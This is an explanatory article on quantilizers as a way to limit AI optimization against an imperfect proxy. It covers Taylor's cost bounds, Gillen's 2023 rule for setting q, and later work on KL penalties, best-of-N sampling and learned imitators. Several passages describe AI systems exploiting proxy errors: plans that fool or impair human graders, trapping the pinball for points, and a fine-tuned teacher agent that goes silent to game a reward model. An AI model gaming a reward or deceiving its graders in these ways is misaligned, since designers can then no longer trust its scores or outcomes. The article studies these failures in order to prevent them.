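# Jeremy Gillen on quantilizers

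## Taylor's quantilizer, 2015–2016

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an AI system that limits how hard the system pursues its goal. It picks at random from the best few percent of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take in the same position, whereas a conventional design takes whichever action scores highest. This is meant to provide some of the benefit of a capable optimizer while keeping the system's behavior close to things people already tolerate. Researchers class it as soft optimization (also called mild optimization), the deliberately limited optimization of an imperfect goal. The topic page *Quantilization*, on the forum LessWrong, describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

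Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers in 2015 while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. In January 2023, Jeremy Gillen, an independent alignment researcher who earlier worked on a team at MIRI, proposed a rule for deciding how hard a quantilizer should optimize. He later came to think that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, is harder than that work implied.

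### Why maximizing a proxy goes wrong

An AI's designers care about the true utility of an outcome, which is how good it really is by their standards. The AI has no direct access to true utility, so it works from a proxy, an imperfect estimate. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's workshop paper on quantilizers, gives the example of a system tasked with making money on the stock market, whose proxy counts only the money.

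That proxy is a decent guide among the trades an ordinary broker would make, since more profit is usually better and no single trade threatens the market. A far more capable system searches a much wider set of strategies, and some of the most profitable may crash the market. Because the proxy doesn't penalize a crash, a maximizer will always choose a strategy that causes one if it earns even slightly more than the best harmless strategy.

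This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the true utility once someone optimizes it hard. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Even a proxy that is accurate on average can fail this way. If a person would take some action one time in a million, the proxy could overrate it by 10,000 and add only 0.01 to the average error over the actions a person might take, but a maximizer can select that action directly.

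An older remedy is satisficing, which means accepting any action that is good enough. In a survey of open problems in alignment, Taylor et al. (2016) explained why this may not help. If a clever system is told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability, the first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, and it would accept that plan because it meets the threshold. The threshold doesn't determine which acceptable action the system picks. A satisficer might even build a maximizer to do its job, as MIRI pointed out. A quantilizer would rarely do this if ordinary behavior rarely includes it.

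### How a quantilizer chooses

The procedure starts from a base distribution γ, which gives the probability of each ordinary action. The system calculates the expected proxy value of every action and ranks the actions from best to worst. It then goes down the ranking, adding up base probabilities until the total reaches a chosen fraction q, and discards the remaining actions. If the last action would push the total past q, only the part of its probability needed to reach q counts. The system then picks one of the kept actions at random, with each action's counted probability divided by q.

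Suppose a trading system can choose from four strategies, with the proxy values and base probabilities below. The last three columns give the probability that each kind of system picks each strategy.

| Strategy | Proxy value | Base probability | Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme that crashes the market | 100 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 100% |
| Aggressive but harmless trading | 4 | 9% | 45% | 90% | 0% |
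| Picking individual stocks | 2 | 30% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Buying an index fund | 1 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At q = 1, the quantilizer samples from γ and imitates ordinary behavior. As q shrinks toward zero, it optimizes more strongly and approaches a maximizer restricted to actions that have some probability under γ.

The "top 10%" here is a share of base probability, not of the number of actions. A superintelligent system might think of a thousand trivial variations on the crash scheme, which would fill the top of any simple list. But if people try schemes of this kind 1% of the time, all the variations together have only 1% of the probability in γ, so they would not fill its top tenth. The ranking can also be over policies, which are complete plans for what the AI does in each situation, and the mathematics stays the same.

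The method is easy to approximate for moderate values of q. The system draws many samples from γ, scores them with the proxy and picks at random among the highest-scoring ones. This takes about a hundred draws for each action it keeps at q = 0.01, but about a billion when q is one in a billion, where the system would need a more efficient search method.

### The bound on hidden costs

In the table the crash scheme gets 1/q times its base probability, five times at q = 0.2 and ten times at q = 0.1. No action under any quantilizer can get more. Write P(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. An action above the line has P(a) = γ(a)/q, an action below it has P(a) = 0, and an action on the line falls somewhere between. So for every action

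P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, such as harm that the proxy leaves out. Taylor's own example takes the amount by which an action turns out worse, in true utility, than doing nothing, and counts it as zero if the action turns out better. The quantilizer's expected cost is the sum of P(a)c(a) over all actions. Replacing each P(a) with the larger number γ(a)/q can only increase that sum, because no c(a) is negative. This gives

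Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

The sum on the right is the expected cost of sampling from γ. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore has at most ten times the expected cost of ordinary behavior, and one with q = 0.01 has at most a hundred times. This bound holds even if nobody knows what c is or where it is large.

The bound applies to a disaster if the cost is 1 when the disaster happens and 0 when it does not, because the expected cost is then the disaster's probability. If ordinary behavior leads to the disaster one time in 10,000, then at q = 0.01 the probability is at most 100 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100. That is a high risk for an irreversible catastrophe. Using the bound to keep the risk to one in a million at the same q would require a base distribution with a risk of one in 100 million, so the base distribution has to be much safer than the result the designers want.

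*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the idea to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected it, but a hard enough search by the wrong criterion might leave only bad apples to choose from.

### Why no other rule does better under the same cap

Taylor's September 2015 argument for choosing this rule over other cautious rules has two steps. The first is to show that any rule that respects the bound for every possible cost function must give each action a probability of at most γ(a)/q. Suppose a rule gives some action more than that, and the hidden cost falls entirely on that action. The rule's expected cost is then more than 1/q times that of γ, which breaks the bound.

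The second step is to find the distribution with the highest expected proxy value that stays under the caps. That distribution gives the top-ranked action all the probability its cap allows, then does the same for the next action, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. They reach 1 exactly when the chosen actions cover a fraction q of the base distribution, so this distribution is the quantilizer. Any other permitted distribution moves some probability from a higher-ranked action to a lower-ranked one, so its expected proxy value cannot be higher.

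The argument also explains why a quantilizer chooses its action at random. Suppose a system always took the seemingly moderate action at the 95th percentile. If that action had a base probability of one in a million, any hidden harm from it would become a million times more likely. A system that subtracts a penalty for unusual actions and then takes the single best one has the same weakness, because it also settles on one action, which may be the one with the hidden harm.

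All of this assumes the worst about the cost function. Taylor et al. describe quantilizing as optimal against the least convenient cost function that does not assign much expected cost to the average action. Designers who knew more could do better. For example, if they knew that the proxy was never off by more than 0.05 on any action, they could maximize it and get a true score at most 0.05 below the top proxy score. The case for quantilizing is strongest when designers know only about the average cost of ordinary behavior.

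### From hidden costs to true utility

In January 2016 Taylor applied the same reasoning to Goodhart's law directly. She supposed that the proxy differs from the true utility by at most k on average, when actions come from the base distribution. The size of that error is never negative, so it counts as a cost, and the bound above applies to it. Under the quantilizer the average error is at most k/q. It follows that

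expected true utility ≥ expected proxy value − k/q.

No better general guarantee is possible for a given q, because the error could be exactly k/q on every action the quantilizer keeps and zero on all others. Taylor also showed that if an adversary can choose the true utility within the limit k, the best response is a quantilizer for some q, unless no quantilizer can guarantee a better result than doing nothing. In that case, the system should do nothing.

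The bound leaves q open, and an example shows what is at stake in the choice. Let the proxy values of ordinary actions be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top fraction q then has values from 1 − q to 1, with an average of 1 − q/2, so the guaranteed true utility is

1 − q/2 − k/q.

Lowering q reduces the first loss, q/2, which is at most 1/2, but raises the second loss, k/q, which has no upper bound. The guarantee is highest when the two losses are equal, at q = √(2k), where it equals 1 − √(2k). For k = 0.01, the values are as follows.

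| q | Expected proxy value | Largest possible average error, k/q | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.20 | 0.775 |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1.00 | −0.005 |

The best choice is to keep about the top 14%. At q = 0.02 the guarantee is no better than for plain imitation, and at q = 0.01 it disappears. An average error of 0.01 can then no longer rule out a bad result, though the true utility might still be close to 0.995.

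Anyone tuning such a system by its proxy score would see it improve steadily down the table. *Embedded Agency* criticizes quantilizers in general because adjusting a parameter seems to improve performance while it increases risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. Designers need to know k to decide where to stop. If they choose q = 0.14 because they believe k is 0.01, but k is really 0.1, the guarantee drops from 0.86 to about 0.22. Taylor's result takes k as given. In 2023, Gillen proposed getting k from a generalization bound, an upper limit on a learned model's average error on new cases of the kind in its training data.

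The best q also depends on how much optimizing could gain. If every ordinary action had the same proxy value, optimizing could only introduce error, so the best choice would be q = 1.

### The limits Taylor acknowledged

Taylor acknowledged that the guarantees leave much to the designers. Taylor et al. called the base distribution the main problem. A random draw from it must be safe, but a random draw from its top 1% must be likely to solve the task. MIRI reported her finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where the increases in risk can multiply from one decision to the next.

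Her other worry was that many everyday actions might turn out either very good or very bad through long chains of consequences. Suppose half of them are worth +1,000 in true utility and the other half −1,000. Sampling from γ then gives an average of zero. If the proxy happened to rank the harmful actions higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 would keep only those, and its average would be −1,000. The cost bound still holds, but it limits only the harms and doesn't preserve the benefits that had balanced them. Taylor left open how often this would matter in practice.

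She suggested one way to get more out of the design, which she called targeted-impact quantilization. The designers would pick out a restricted domain in which the system must have low impact, without requiring low impact overall. The system could then gain much of the benefit of maximizing without a proportional rise in cost. She left open what an agent this cautious could achieve, and asked in particular whether it could do anything as demanding as shutting down rogue AI projects.

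## January 2023: Gillen's rule for how hard to optimize

Gillen published his rule on 2 January 2023 in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a post he wrote in a research training program where John Wentworth mentored him. He first objects to choosing q from a limit on cost. Taylor's cost bound allows this in principle. If ordinary behavior has an expected cost of 0.001 and the designers can tolerate 0.01, then q = 0.1 keeps them within the limit. But the designers can't supply either number, because they don't know the cost function or how much cost is too much.

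Gillen proposed measuring how reliable the proxy is on ordinary policies and using that measurement to decide how hard to optimize. He hoped this would let designers make do with an imperfect utility function, or one that covers a single task and leaves the system uncertain about everything else.

Gillen acknowledged that Taylor's second bound, which uses the proxy's average error k, already gives a value for q. He had come across her proof only a few days before posting, and was a little disappointed because he had thought his result was completely new. Unlike hers, his version uses a proxy that represents its own uncertainty, and it measures reliability with a quantity that designers can also use to train the proxy.

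### The argument step by step

In Gillen's version, each policy π has a true utility V(π) between 0 and 1. The proxy, written ϕ, is a probability distribution over utility functions. For each policy, it gives a curve over the possible utilities from 0 to 1, and a narrower curve means a more certain estimate. A system might learn ϕ from labelled examples of people performing tasks. Gillen told a commenter that ϕ then stays fixed during deployment, so the system can't become ever more certain that it has found the true utility.

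The measure of reliability is log loss, −log ϕ(V(π)|π), where ϕ(V(π)|π) is the height of the curve at the policy's true utility. The loss is low when the curve is tall there, and it grows without limit as the height approaches zero. The generalization bound B is an upper limit on the average loss over ordinary policies:

average of −log ϕ(V(π)|π) under γ ≤ B.

The system's own policy distribution, p, comes from giving each policy a weight L(π), multiplying its base probability by that weight and rescaling so that the total is 1:

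p(π) = γ(π)L(π) / Σ γ(π′)L(π′).

For a quantilizer, L is 1 for the policies it keeps and 0 for the rest. Gillen extended q to any choice of weights by defining it as the average of L under γ, divided by the largest value of L. For a quantilizer, this is still the kept fraction. For any other weights, 1/q is still the largest factor by which any policy's base probability is multiplied, so Taylor's bound on nonnegative costs also applies.

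Gillen also used q to express optimization power. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, had defined a measure of intelligence based on the share of random policies that do at least as well as a given one. A quantilizer scores about −log q on that scale. In base 2, this is the number of times it has halved the space of options. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 over human actions would be roughly as capable as a one-in-a-thousand person, though Gillen warned against relying on that intuition.

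Log loss can't serve directly as the cost because it is negative wherever the curve is taller than 1. Gillen fixed this by adding a constant C, but his formula has a sign error. It sets C to the lowest possible log loss, so if that is −1.5, adding C lowers the minimum to −3. C has to be minus the lowest log loss (+1.5 in this example), which is the logarithm of the greatest height any of the curves reaches. His later remark about "adding the modal log density" fits this reading, since a curve is tallest at its mode.

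With the sign corrected, log loss plus C is never negative, and its average under γ is at most B + C. So

average log loss under p ≤ (B + C)/q − C.

With B = 0.5 and C = 1.5, the right-hand side is 2/0.25 − 1.5 = 6.5 at q = 0.25 and 0.5 at q = 1. These numbers are easier to interpret if every curve is a bell curve of the same width. A peak height of e^1.5, about 4.5, then means a standard deviation of about 0.09, and the loss depends only on the squared distance between the curve's center and the true utility. The last column converts the loss into a typical error (the square root of the average squared error), ignoring the edges at 0 and 1.

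| q | Largest possible average log loss | Typical error in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 6.5 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 18.5 | 0.56 |

The last step is to choose p. For each candidate distribution, Gillen considers every utility function that satisfies the inequality and finds the one that gives the lowest expected utility. He then picks the distribution for which this worst case is best. Stronger optimization selects policies with higher proxy values, but it also lowers q, which allows more utility functions, including worse ones. The best distribution balances these effects, and a more reliable proxy favors stronger optimization.

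The inequality is usually loose, because it assumes that ϕ is as wrong as it can be on exactly the policies the system favors. Gillen thought this acceptable, since optimization selects for upward errors and should bring the real loss closer to the limit as q shrinks. The constant C also makes the inequality loose, and Gillen listed this among the problems he still wanted to solve. If ϕ makes a very confident prediction about even one policy, with a peak height of 90, then C is 4.5, and at q = 0.25 the limit is 15.5 instead of 6.5, although B hasn't changed.

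### Where the bound would come from

Gillen regarded generalization bounds as fairly easy to get. The simplest way is to set aside some validation data, which the system doesn't see in training, and measure the average loss on it. A concentration inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, then turns the measurement into a bound. Suppose the curves never fall below a height of 0.0001, so each loss lies between −1.5 and about 9.2. If 25,000 validation examples give an average loss of 0.4, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true average below about 0.5 with 99% confidence. The bound depends on the minimum height, because without it a single rare policy missing from the sample could have an enormous loss.

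Without a validation set, designers could use a bound from learning theory, but these bounds are much looser. Gillen cited one that limits a classifier's error to about 16%, when its true error is an estimated 1.8%. The classifier was trained on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits.

A loose bound on the error is safe but wastes capability. In the earlier example with evenly spread proxy values, designers who know that the average error is 0.01 can keep the top 14% and, by Taylor's simpler bound, guarantee a true utility of 0.86. If they can show from their theory only that the average error is below 0.1, they will keep the top 45%. They can then prove a true utility of only 0.55, although they secure about 0.75 because the average error is still 0.01.

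Gillen tested the full method on a toy model. He gave each policy a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and made up a generalization bound more than ten times the actual expected loss, to match the looseness of the MNIST result. He used standard convex optimization software to find the worst utility function for a given policy distribution, and a search he called "hacky" to look for the best distribution. He said a more efficient way to solve the problem was still needed. The toy model illustrates the mathematics but doesn't test whether a learned proxy would have a useful bound in practice.

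### Why the highest-scoring policies may drop out

In some of these runs, the best distribution was an ordinary quantilizer. In others, it left out the policies with the highest proxy values because the estimate there was too noisy. This is the main difference from Taylor's result, in which the best distribution always includes those policies.

The reason is that the two bounds place different limits on the adversary who picks the worst utility function. Under Taylor's bound, the adversary has a fixed total amount of error and can apply it equally well to any policy the system keeps, so skipping the top policies would give up proxy value without making the system safer. Under Gillen's bound, an error of a given size counts less toward the adversary's limit where the curve is wide and more where it is narrow. With bell curves, the adversary does the most damage by lowering each policy's utility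 in proportion to the square of its standard deviation.

Suppose one group of policies has a proxy value of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and another has a proxy value of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The first group's standard deviation is four times as large, so the adversary lowers its value 16 times as much. If the second group falls by 0.02, to 0.78, the first falls by 0.32, to 0.58. The system should prefer the second group, even though the first has the higher proxy value.

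A commenter argued that the result would still always be a scaled-up piece of the base distribution, with the relative probabilities of the kept policies unchanged. If a kept policy were below its maximum weight while a worse one still had some probability, moving probability to the better one would raise the score without changing q. Gillen agreed that this explained his experiments. His rule is like quantilizing by each policy's worst-case value instead of its proxy value, except that the worst-case values shift whenever the distribution changes.

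In May 2023, Alex Altair asked in *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* why quantilizers don't always sample from, say, the 90th to the 99th percentile. Gillen answered that it depends on what the designers know. A cut-off helps if they know the proxy gets worse quickly toward the top, but not if they know only a limit on its average error.

The cut-off therefore works only if ϕ is uncertain in the right places. Gillen thought this was easier to achieve than getting the values right. Human values are complex, but a rule such as "be more uncertain the further a situation is from the training data" is simple, and a system could learn it and apply it widely. The bound B does little to show whether the system has done so. A policy with a base probability of one in a million could have a log loss of 100,000 and add only 0.1 to the average. If ϕ is confidently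 wrong about such a policy, the cut-off won't remove it, and the only remaining protection is that its probability can increase by at most a factor of 1/q.

### Whether other penalties would do as well

One commenter agreed that making the trade-off explicit was useful but doubted that the method was special, since almost any way of restraining an optimizer is optimal for some worst-case problem. The commenter gave the example of the KL penalty, which is common in training language models on human feedback. It subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the expected reward. KL divergence is the average, under the new distribution, of the logarithm of how much more likely each action has become. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) had shown that such penalties hedge against an imagined adversary who changes the rewards within a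 limited set, and had described that set for KL and a related family of divergences. On this view, designers should ask which worst-case problem best matches the one they face.

A small calculation supports the point. The best policy under a KL penalty gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with its proxy value, so it also has a q in Gillen's sense. The calculation compares a quantilizer with two KL-penalized systems, one tuned to the same q and the other to the same KL divergence. The proxy values of ordinary actions are again spread evenly from 0 to 1.

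| System | Expected proxy value | KL divergence from γ | Largest rise in any action's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 0.90 | 1.61 | 5 times |
| KL penalty with the same q | 0.81 | 0.64 | 5 times |
| KL penalty with the same divergence | 0.93 | 1.61 | 13.6 times |

The quantilizer is better if the designers care about the largest rise, and the KL penalty is better if they care about the divergence.

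Gillen agreed with the general claim. He said the most novel part of his post was the argument that his worst-case problem is the one designers want to solve, which is how to get as much utility as possible without selecting for the proxy's upward errors. He added that his bound has an intuitive meaning and that designers can determine it without just guessing a number.

Later work gives some support for capping the largest rise in any action's probability rather than penalizing KL divergence, at least when the proxy's errors can be extreme. Raising an action from a base probability of one in a billion to one in a hundred adds only about 0.15 to the KL divergence, while a quantilizer with q = 0.2 could raise it to no more than five in a billion. If the proxy overrates that action enormously, the KL penalty won't stop the system from exploiting it. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and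 Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge ones are not vanishingly rare, some policies get arbitrarily high reward with no more true utility than the original model. When errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty does raise true utility, and the reward models they measured looked light-tailed. Their result also matters less in Gillen's setting, where utilities lie between 0 and 1, so no error can exceed 1.

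KL penalties may also fail to keep a system's behavior varied. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that under common settings, such as a weak penalty, the optimal distribution concentrates on a single region of high reward. A quantilizer can concentrate on one region only if that region already has a probability of at least q in the base distribution.

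None of this settles whether designers should plan for the worst case. Gillen justified doing so by arguing that an optimizer seeks out the proxy's errors, and that an adversary with a limited budget is a simple model of this. By May 2023 he was no longer happy with that justification and encouraged others to look for alternatives based on different knowledge of how the proxy relates to true utility.

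### How much of the problem remains

Gillen opens the post by saying that the method can solve the problem behind Goodhart's law. A commenter thought it would only limit the damage, since some selection for errors would remain, though hopefully too little to cause a bad outcome. Gillen conceded that the system would still slightly favor policies the proxy overrates, but argued that the amount should stay constant as the proxy improves and the system optimizes harder. In the evenly spread example with Taylor's bound, it even shrinks. When the average error falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the best q falls from 0.14 to 0.014, and the largest possible loss from error falls from 0.07 to 0.007. This holds only if the designers lower q no faster than the measured error allows.

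The same commenter doubted that people would show such restraint, because it will always be tempting to let a system optimize a little more, and they may notice only afterward that they have gone too far. Gillen agreed, but he saw a slight advantage in his rule over the original quantilizer. People might be less inclined to adjust q if it is set by theory rather than picked by hand. Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, had earlier wished for a theoretically optimal setting of the slider between alignment and capability, and Gillen believed he had found it.

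The advantage is probably small, because the rule can be very restrictive. In the evenly spread example, a system may use q = 0.001 only if the proxy's average error is below one in two million. Gillen expected his method to limit capabilities strongly until researchers had much better ways to learn human values, and he wrote that people would be tempted to bypass it. A developer who wants a stronger system could also make the formula permit a smaller q by accepting less confidence in the bound or by choosing validation data on which the proxy does well.

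## January to June 2023: base distributions, long plans and wrong priors

Taylor's bound and Gillen's rule both take the base distribution γ as given, and neither can make up for a bad one. Taylor et al. had asked that most policies in γ be harmless and that useful ones be common enough for the system to find at an acceptable q. Gillen's rule adds a third condition, that people be able to judge how the policies turned out, because he measures the proxy's reliability on labelled examples drawn from γ. *Embedded Agency* had left open where such a distribution would come from.

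### The exchange with Turner and Baker

In a 2022 essay, the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker objected to designs in which one part of a system proposes plans solely to get a high score from another part, the grader. Such a system will look for plans that fool the grader. Suppose the grader is a group of people who spend 5,000 years working out how many diamonds a plan would produce. Some possible plan probably impairs their judgment and makes them report an enormous number, and a search over all plans would find it. Turner and Baker thought a simpler goal wouldn't help, because a grader that scores plans for planting flowers or playing tic-tac-toe could be fooled too.

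They considered quantilizing as a possible solution and asked what the base distribution would be and how to set the threshold. They also doubted that any threshold would select mostly plans that produce a lot of real diamonds if the base distribution were uniform over plans.

Gillen replied in his January post that the base distribution should be a human imitator, or at least a set of policies whose outcomes people can evaluate. The threshold then follows from how reliable the proxy is. He agreed that a uniform distribution would work badly, because a tight generalization bound would be difficult to get, and finding a useful plan would take so much optimization that the bound would have to be extremely good.

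His measure of optimization power, −log q, illustrates the second problem. It counts halvings of the base distribution γ, so a system that starts from a broader distribution needs more of them. Suppose only one random plan in a billion is as good as typical human behavior. Reaching the human level then takes about 30 halvings, and selecting the top thousandth of human behavior takes 10 more. A quantilizer that started from random plans would need a q of about one in a trillion to do as well. The cap on hidden costs would then be a trillion times the average cost of random motor commands, which may be mostly harmless, instead of a thousand times the average cost of human behavior.

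Gillen distrusted his comparison of a 0.001-quantilizer to a one-in-a-thousand person, partly because it leaves out generality. Kosoy's measure averages over many environments. A person who stands out among a thousand is usually good at more than one thing, but the quantilizer only picks a policy that scores well on its own proxy.

A railroad example shows how much a quantilizer's base distribution matters. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) describe a junction with two switches and four possible settings, one of which makes two trains collide. Their proxy scores the other three settings correctly but gives the crash the highest score. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 and a uniform base distribution would choose the crash every time. If the base distribution were instead the behavior of operators who cause a crash one time in 10,000, the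 probability would be at most 1 in 2,500. Cross and colleagues also proved that, in a finite world where people consider no state perfect, a proxy that misvalues just one state can lead to the worst outcome under unlimited optimization. They cite this as a reason to consider designs such as quantilizers.

Gillen's reply answers only part of the objection. Turner's concern is with a system whose final aim is a high score, however strongly it optimizes. A quantilizer still ranks policies by their score, so it limits how far the system can exploit the grader's mistakes but doesn't remove those mistakes. Gillen had first written that any useful agent must do something equivalent to optimizing against a grader, and that Turner and Baker had no concrete alternative. He said he would remove that paragraph after Turner pointed him to later essays that describe an alternative.

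Another problem with using a human imitator came up in a separate online discussion of quantilizers. A very good model of a person might predict a single action with near certainty. If that action has 99% of the base probability, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 must choose it at least 90% of the time, so it can hardly improve on the person. If the model is less accurate, the variety in its predictions may reflect its mistakes more than anything the person might do. One suggested fix was to vary the circumstances slightly, for example by changing the order of the options or imagining that the person had just thought of a random word. This gives a range of actions the person could plausibly have taken, though sometimes the variation itself makes the decision worse.

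### Fine-tuned models as soft optimizers

A language model that has learned to predict human text is an obvious candidate for γ. Gillen noted, as others had before him, that such generative models act a lot like soft optimizers once someone fine-tunes them. He proposed training a new distribution p to maximize

average of log L(π) under p − KL(p‖γ),

where L(π) is the weight that his rule gives each policy. The first term favors policies with a high weight, and the second is a KL penalty. Write Z for the average of L under γ, and p* for the distribution γ(π)L(π)/Z, which is the one Gillen wants. The objective is then equal to

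log Z − KL(p‖p*).

KL divergence is zero when two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when p = p*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, had shown this for the usual way of fine-tuning language models, in which log L is the reward.

For an exact quantilizer, L is 0 for every discarded policy, so log L is minus infinity, which training can't handle. Gillen suggested a smooth approximation. If q is 0.1 and each discarded policy gets a weight of e^−5 (about 0.007) instead of 0, the discarded policies together keep about 6% of the probability. No policy becomes more than about 9.4 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. This is slightly below the exact version's limit of 10 times, so the cost bound still holds.

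This isn't yet a training method. The system would need a learned ϕ and a quick way to calculate L for the current policy, whereas Gillen had calculated L for all policies at once in his toy model. He asked readers for suggestions. The research organization Forethought later published an article on risk-averse AIs, and one of the article's writers said in a comment under it that how to train a quantilizer was still an open problem.

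An earlier experiment shows some of the practical difficulty. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, trained quantilizers on three simulated tasks by imitating only the human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. In pinball, for example, the proxy was the game's score, but Carey didn't want the player to earn points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. On all three tasks, the quantilizers got a better true score than systems trained to maximize the proxy. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation at pinball and at driving a car up a hill. On the third task, making a one-legged robot hop, only the strictest quantilizer, with q = 0.01, did substantially better than plain imitation.

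Taylor's guarantee applied only to pinball, because it was the only task where the hidden part of the true score could only lower that score. Carey pointed to two sources of error that the theory leaves out: the system sees only samples from the base distribution, and it learns only an approximation of the quantilizer. A small q makes the first problem worse, since at q = 0.125 fewer than 50 of the 380 pinball games remain to learn from.

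### Whether a learned imitator is safe

If the base distribution is a learned imitator, Taylor's cap is relative to the imitator's probabilities, not those of the people it imitates. Suppose people never take some harmful action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000 because it had too little training data to rule the action out. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then take the action 10% of the time.

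Ordinary training does little to prevent this. It minimizes the KL divergence from the human distribution to the imitator, which is only about 0.01 if the imitator puts 1% of its probability on things people never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argued that the problem is worst in new situations. They studied an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave, giving simpler ones more weight. One hypothesis is that people will act as before until some event that has never happened, and then switch to maximizing the proxy. Past data can't count against this hypothesis, because it has so far made the same predictions as the hypothesis that people will carry on as usual.

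If describing the switch takes Δ extra bits, the new hypothesis has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the old one. Cohen and colleagues used this to prove that a nearly proxy-maximizing policy can have a small KL divergence from the imitator, no matter how safe the imitated people were. More training data helps extremely slowly, because new events that are simple to describe keep occurring.

The same argument applies to quantilizers. If the switch takes 20 bits, about a millionth of the imitator's probability goes to the maximizing policy, and a quantilizer with q = 1/1,000,000 could follow that policy all the time. At q = 0.01 it could do so at most one time in 10,000. The result is much more worrying for strong than for mild optimization, although nobody knows how large Δ would be for a real system.

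Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher talking to a student, and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Mixtral played the student and was also the base distribution for the teacher. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words), over which the agent had a fixed budget for KL divergence from the base distribution. With a budget of 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms), the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the reward model scored each empty reply as neutral, which was worth 0.5 out of 1. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only some of the time.

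GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts and rated the untrained model above the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. A quantilizer's KL divergence from its base is −log q, so 10 nats corresponds to keeping the best 1 in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues thought it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would respond to a student with repeated silence. The silence was bad but not catastrophic, and it was simple for reasons unrelated to maximizing reward, so the experiment supports only part of the theory.

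Their remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it. If three plausible hypotheses give an action 5%, 2% and 0%, it gets 0%. The probabilities then usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. As long as the true description of human behavior is among the plausible hypotheses, no action gets more probability than people give it, so the cap of 1/q holds relative to people's actual behavior. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation, and Cohen and colleagues reported no experiments with the imitator.

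### Evidence from best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling, a common technique, comes close to quantilizing. The system draws N responses from a language model, scores them with a reward model (the proxy), and returns the highest-scoring one. No response becomes more than N times as likely as it was in a single draw, so the technique satisfies Taylor's cap with q = 1/N.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Huang, Block and colleagues proved that best-of-N can perform worse once N passes a critical value. On a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy first rose with N and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising. They also proved a limit on how well any selection method can perform in the worst case. It depends on the proxy's squared error under the base model and on the base model's coverage, meaning how much probability it gives to good responses. If good responses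 make up 1% of the base and the average squared error is 0.0001, then in the worst case any method falls at least 0.025 short of always giving a good response. This limit is a precise version of the requirement that the base distribution contain useful policies often enough.

Designers still have to find the best N. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that for best-of-N the true reward changes direction at most once as N grows, so designers who can measure true reward can search for the peak. Huang and colleagues instead changed the selection rule to limit large departures from the base more strictly, and proved that its performance doesn't get worse as N grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) focuses less on the worst case. Reward models may err in ways a system can anticipate, so the paper draws on techniques for curiosity-driven exploration to make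 the selection pessimistic. This work supports the idea of limiting optimization according to the proxy's reliability, but leaves open whether a quantilizer is the best way to do it.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a similar result for agents in general and calls it "Goldilocks' law". A sufficiently capable agent with an imperfect proxy brings about a catastrophe, but an agent with suitably limited capabilities can use the same proxy to improve on the status quo.

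### Plans with many steps

A quantilizer can make whatever it samples at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If it samples each step of a plan separately, these increases multiply. At q = 0.1, each step can become ten times as likely, so a sequence of five steps can become 100,000 times as likely, and expected harm can rise by the same factor. For example, if people would follow some five-step route to disaster by accident once in a million attempts, quantilizing each step could raise the probability to 1 in 10. Quantilizing whole plans would raise it to at most 1 in 100,000.

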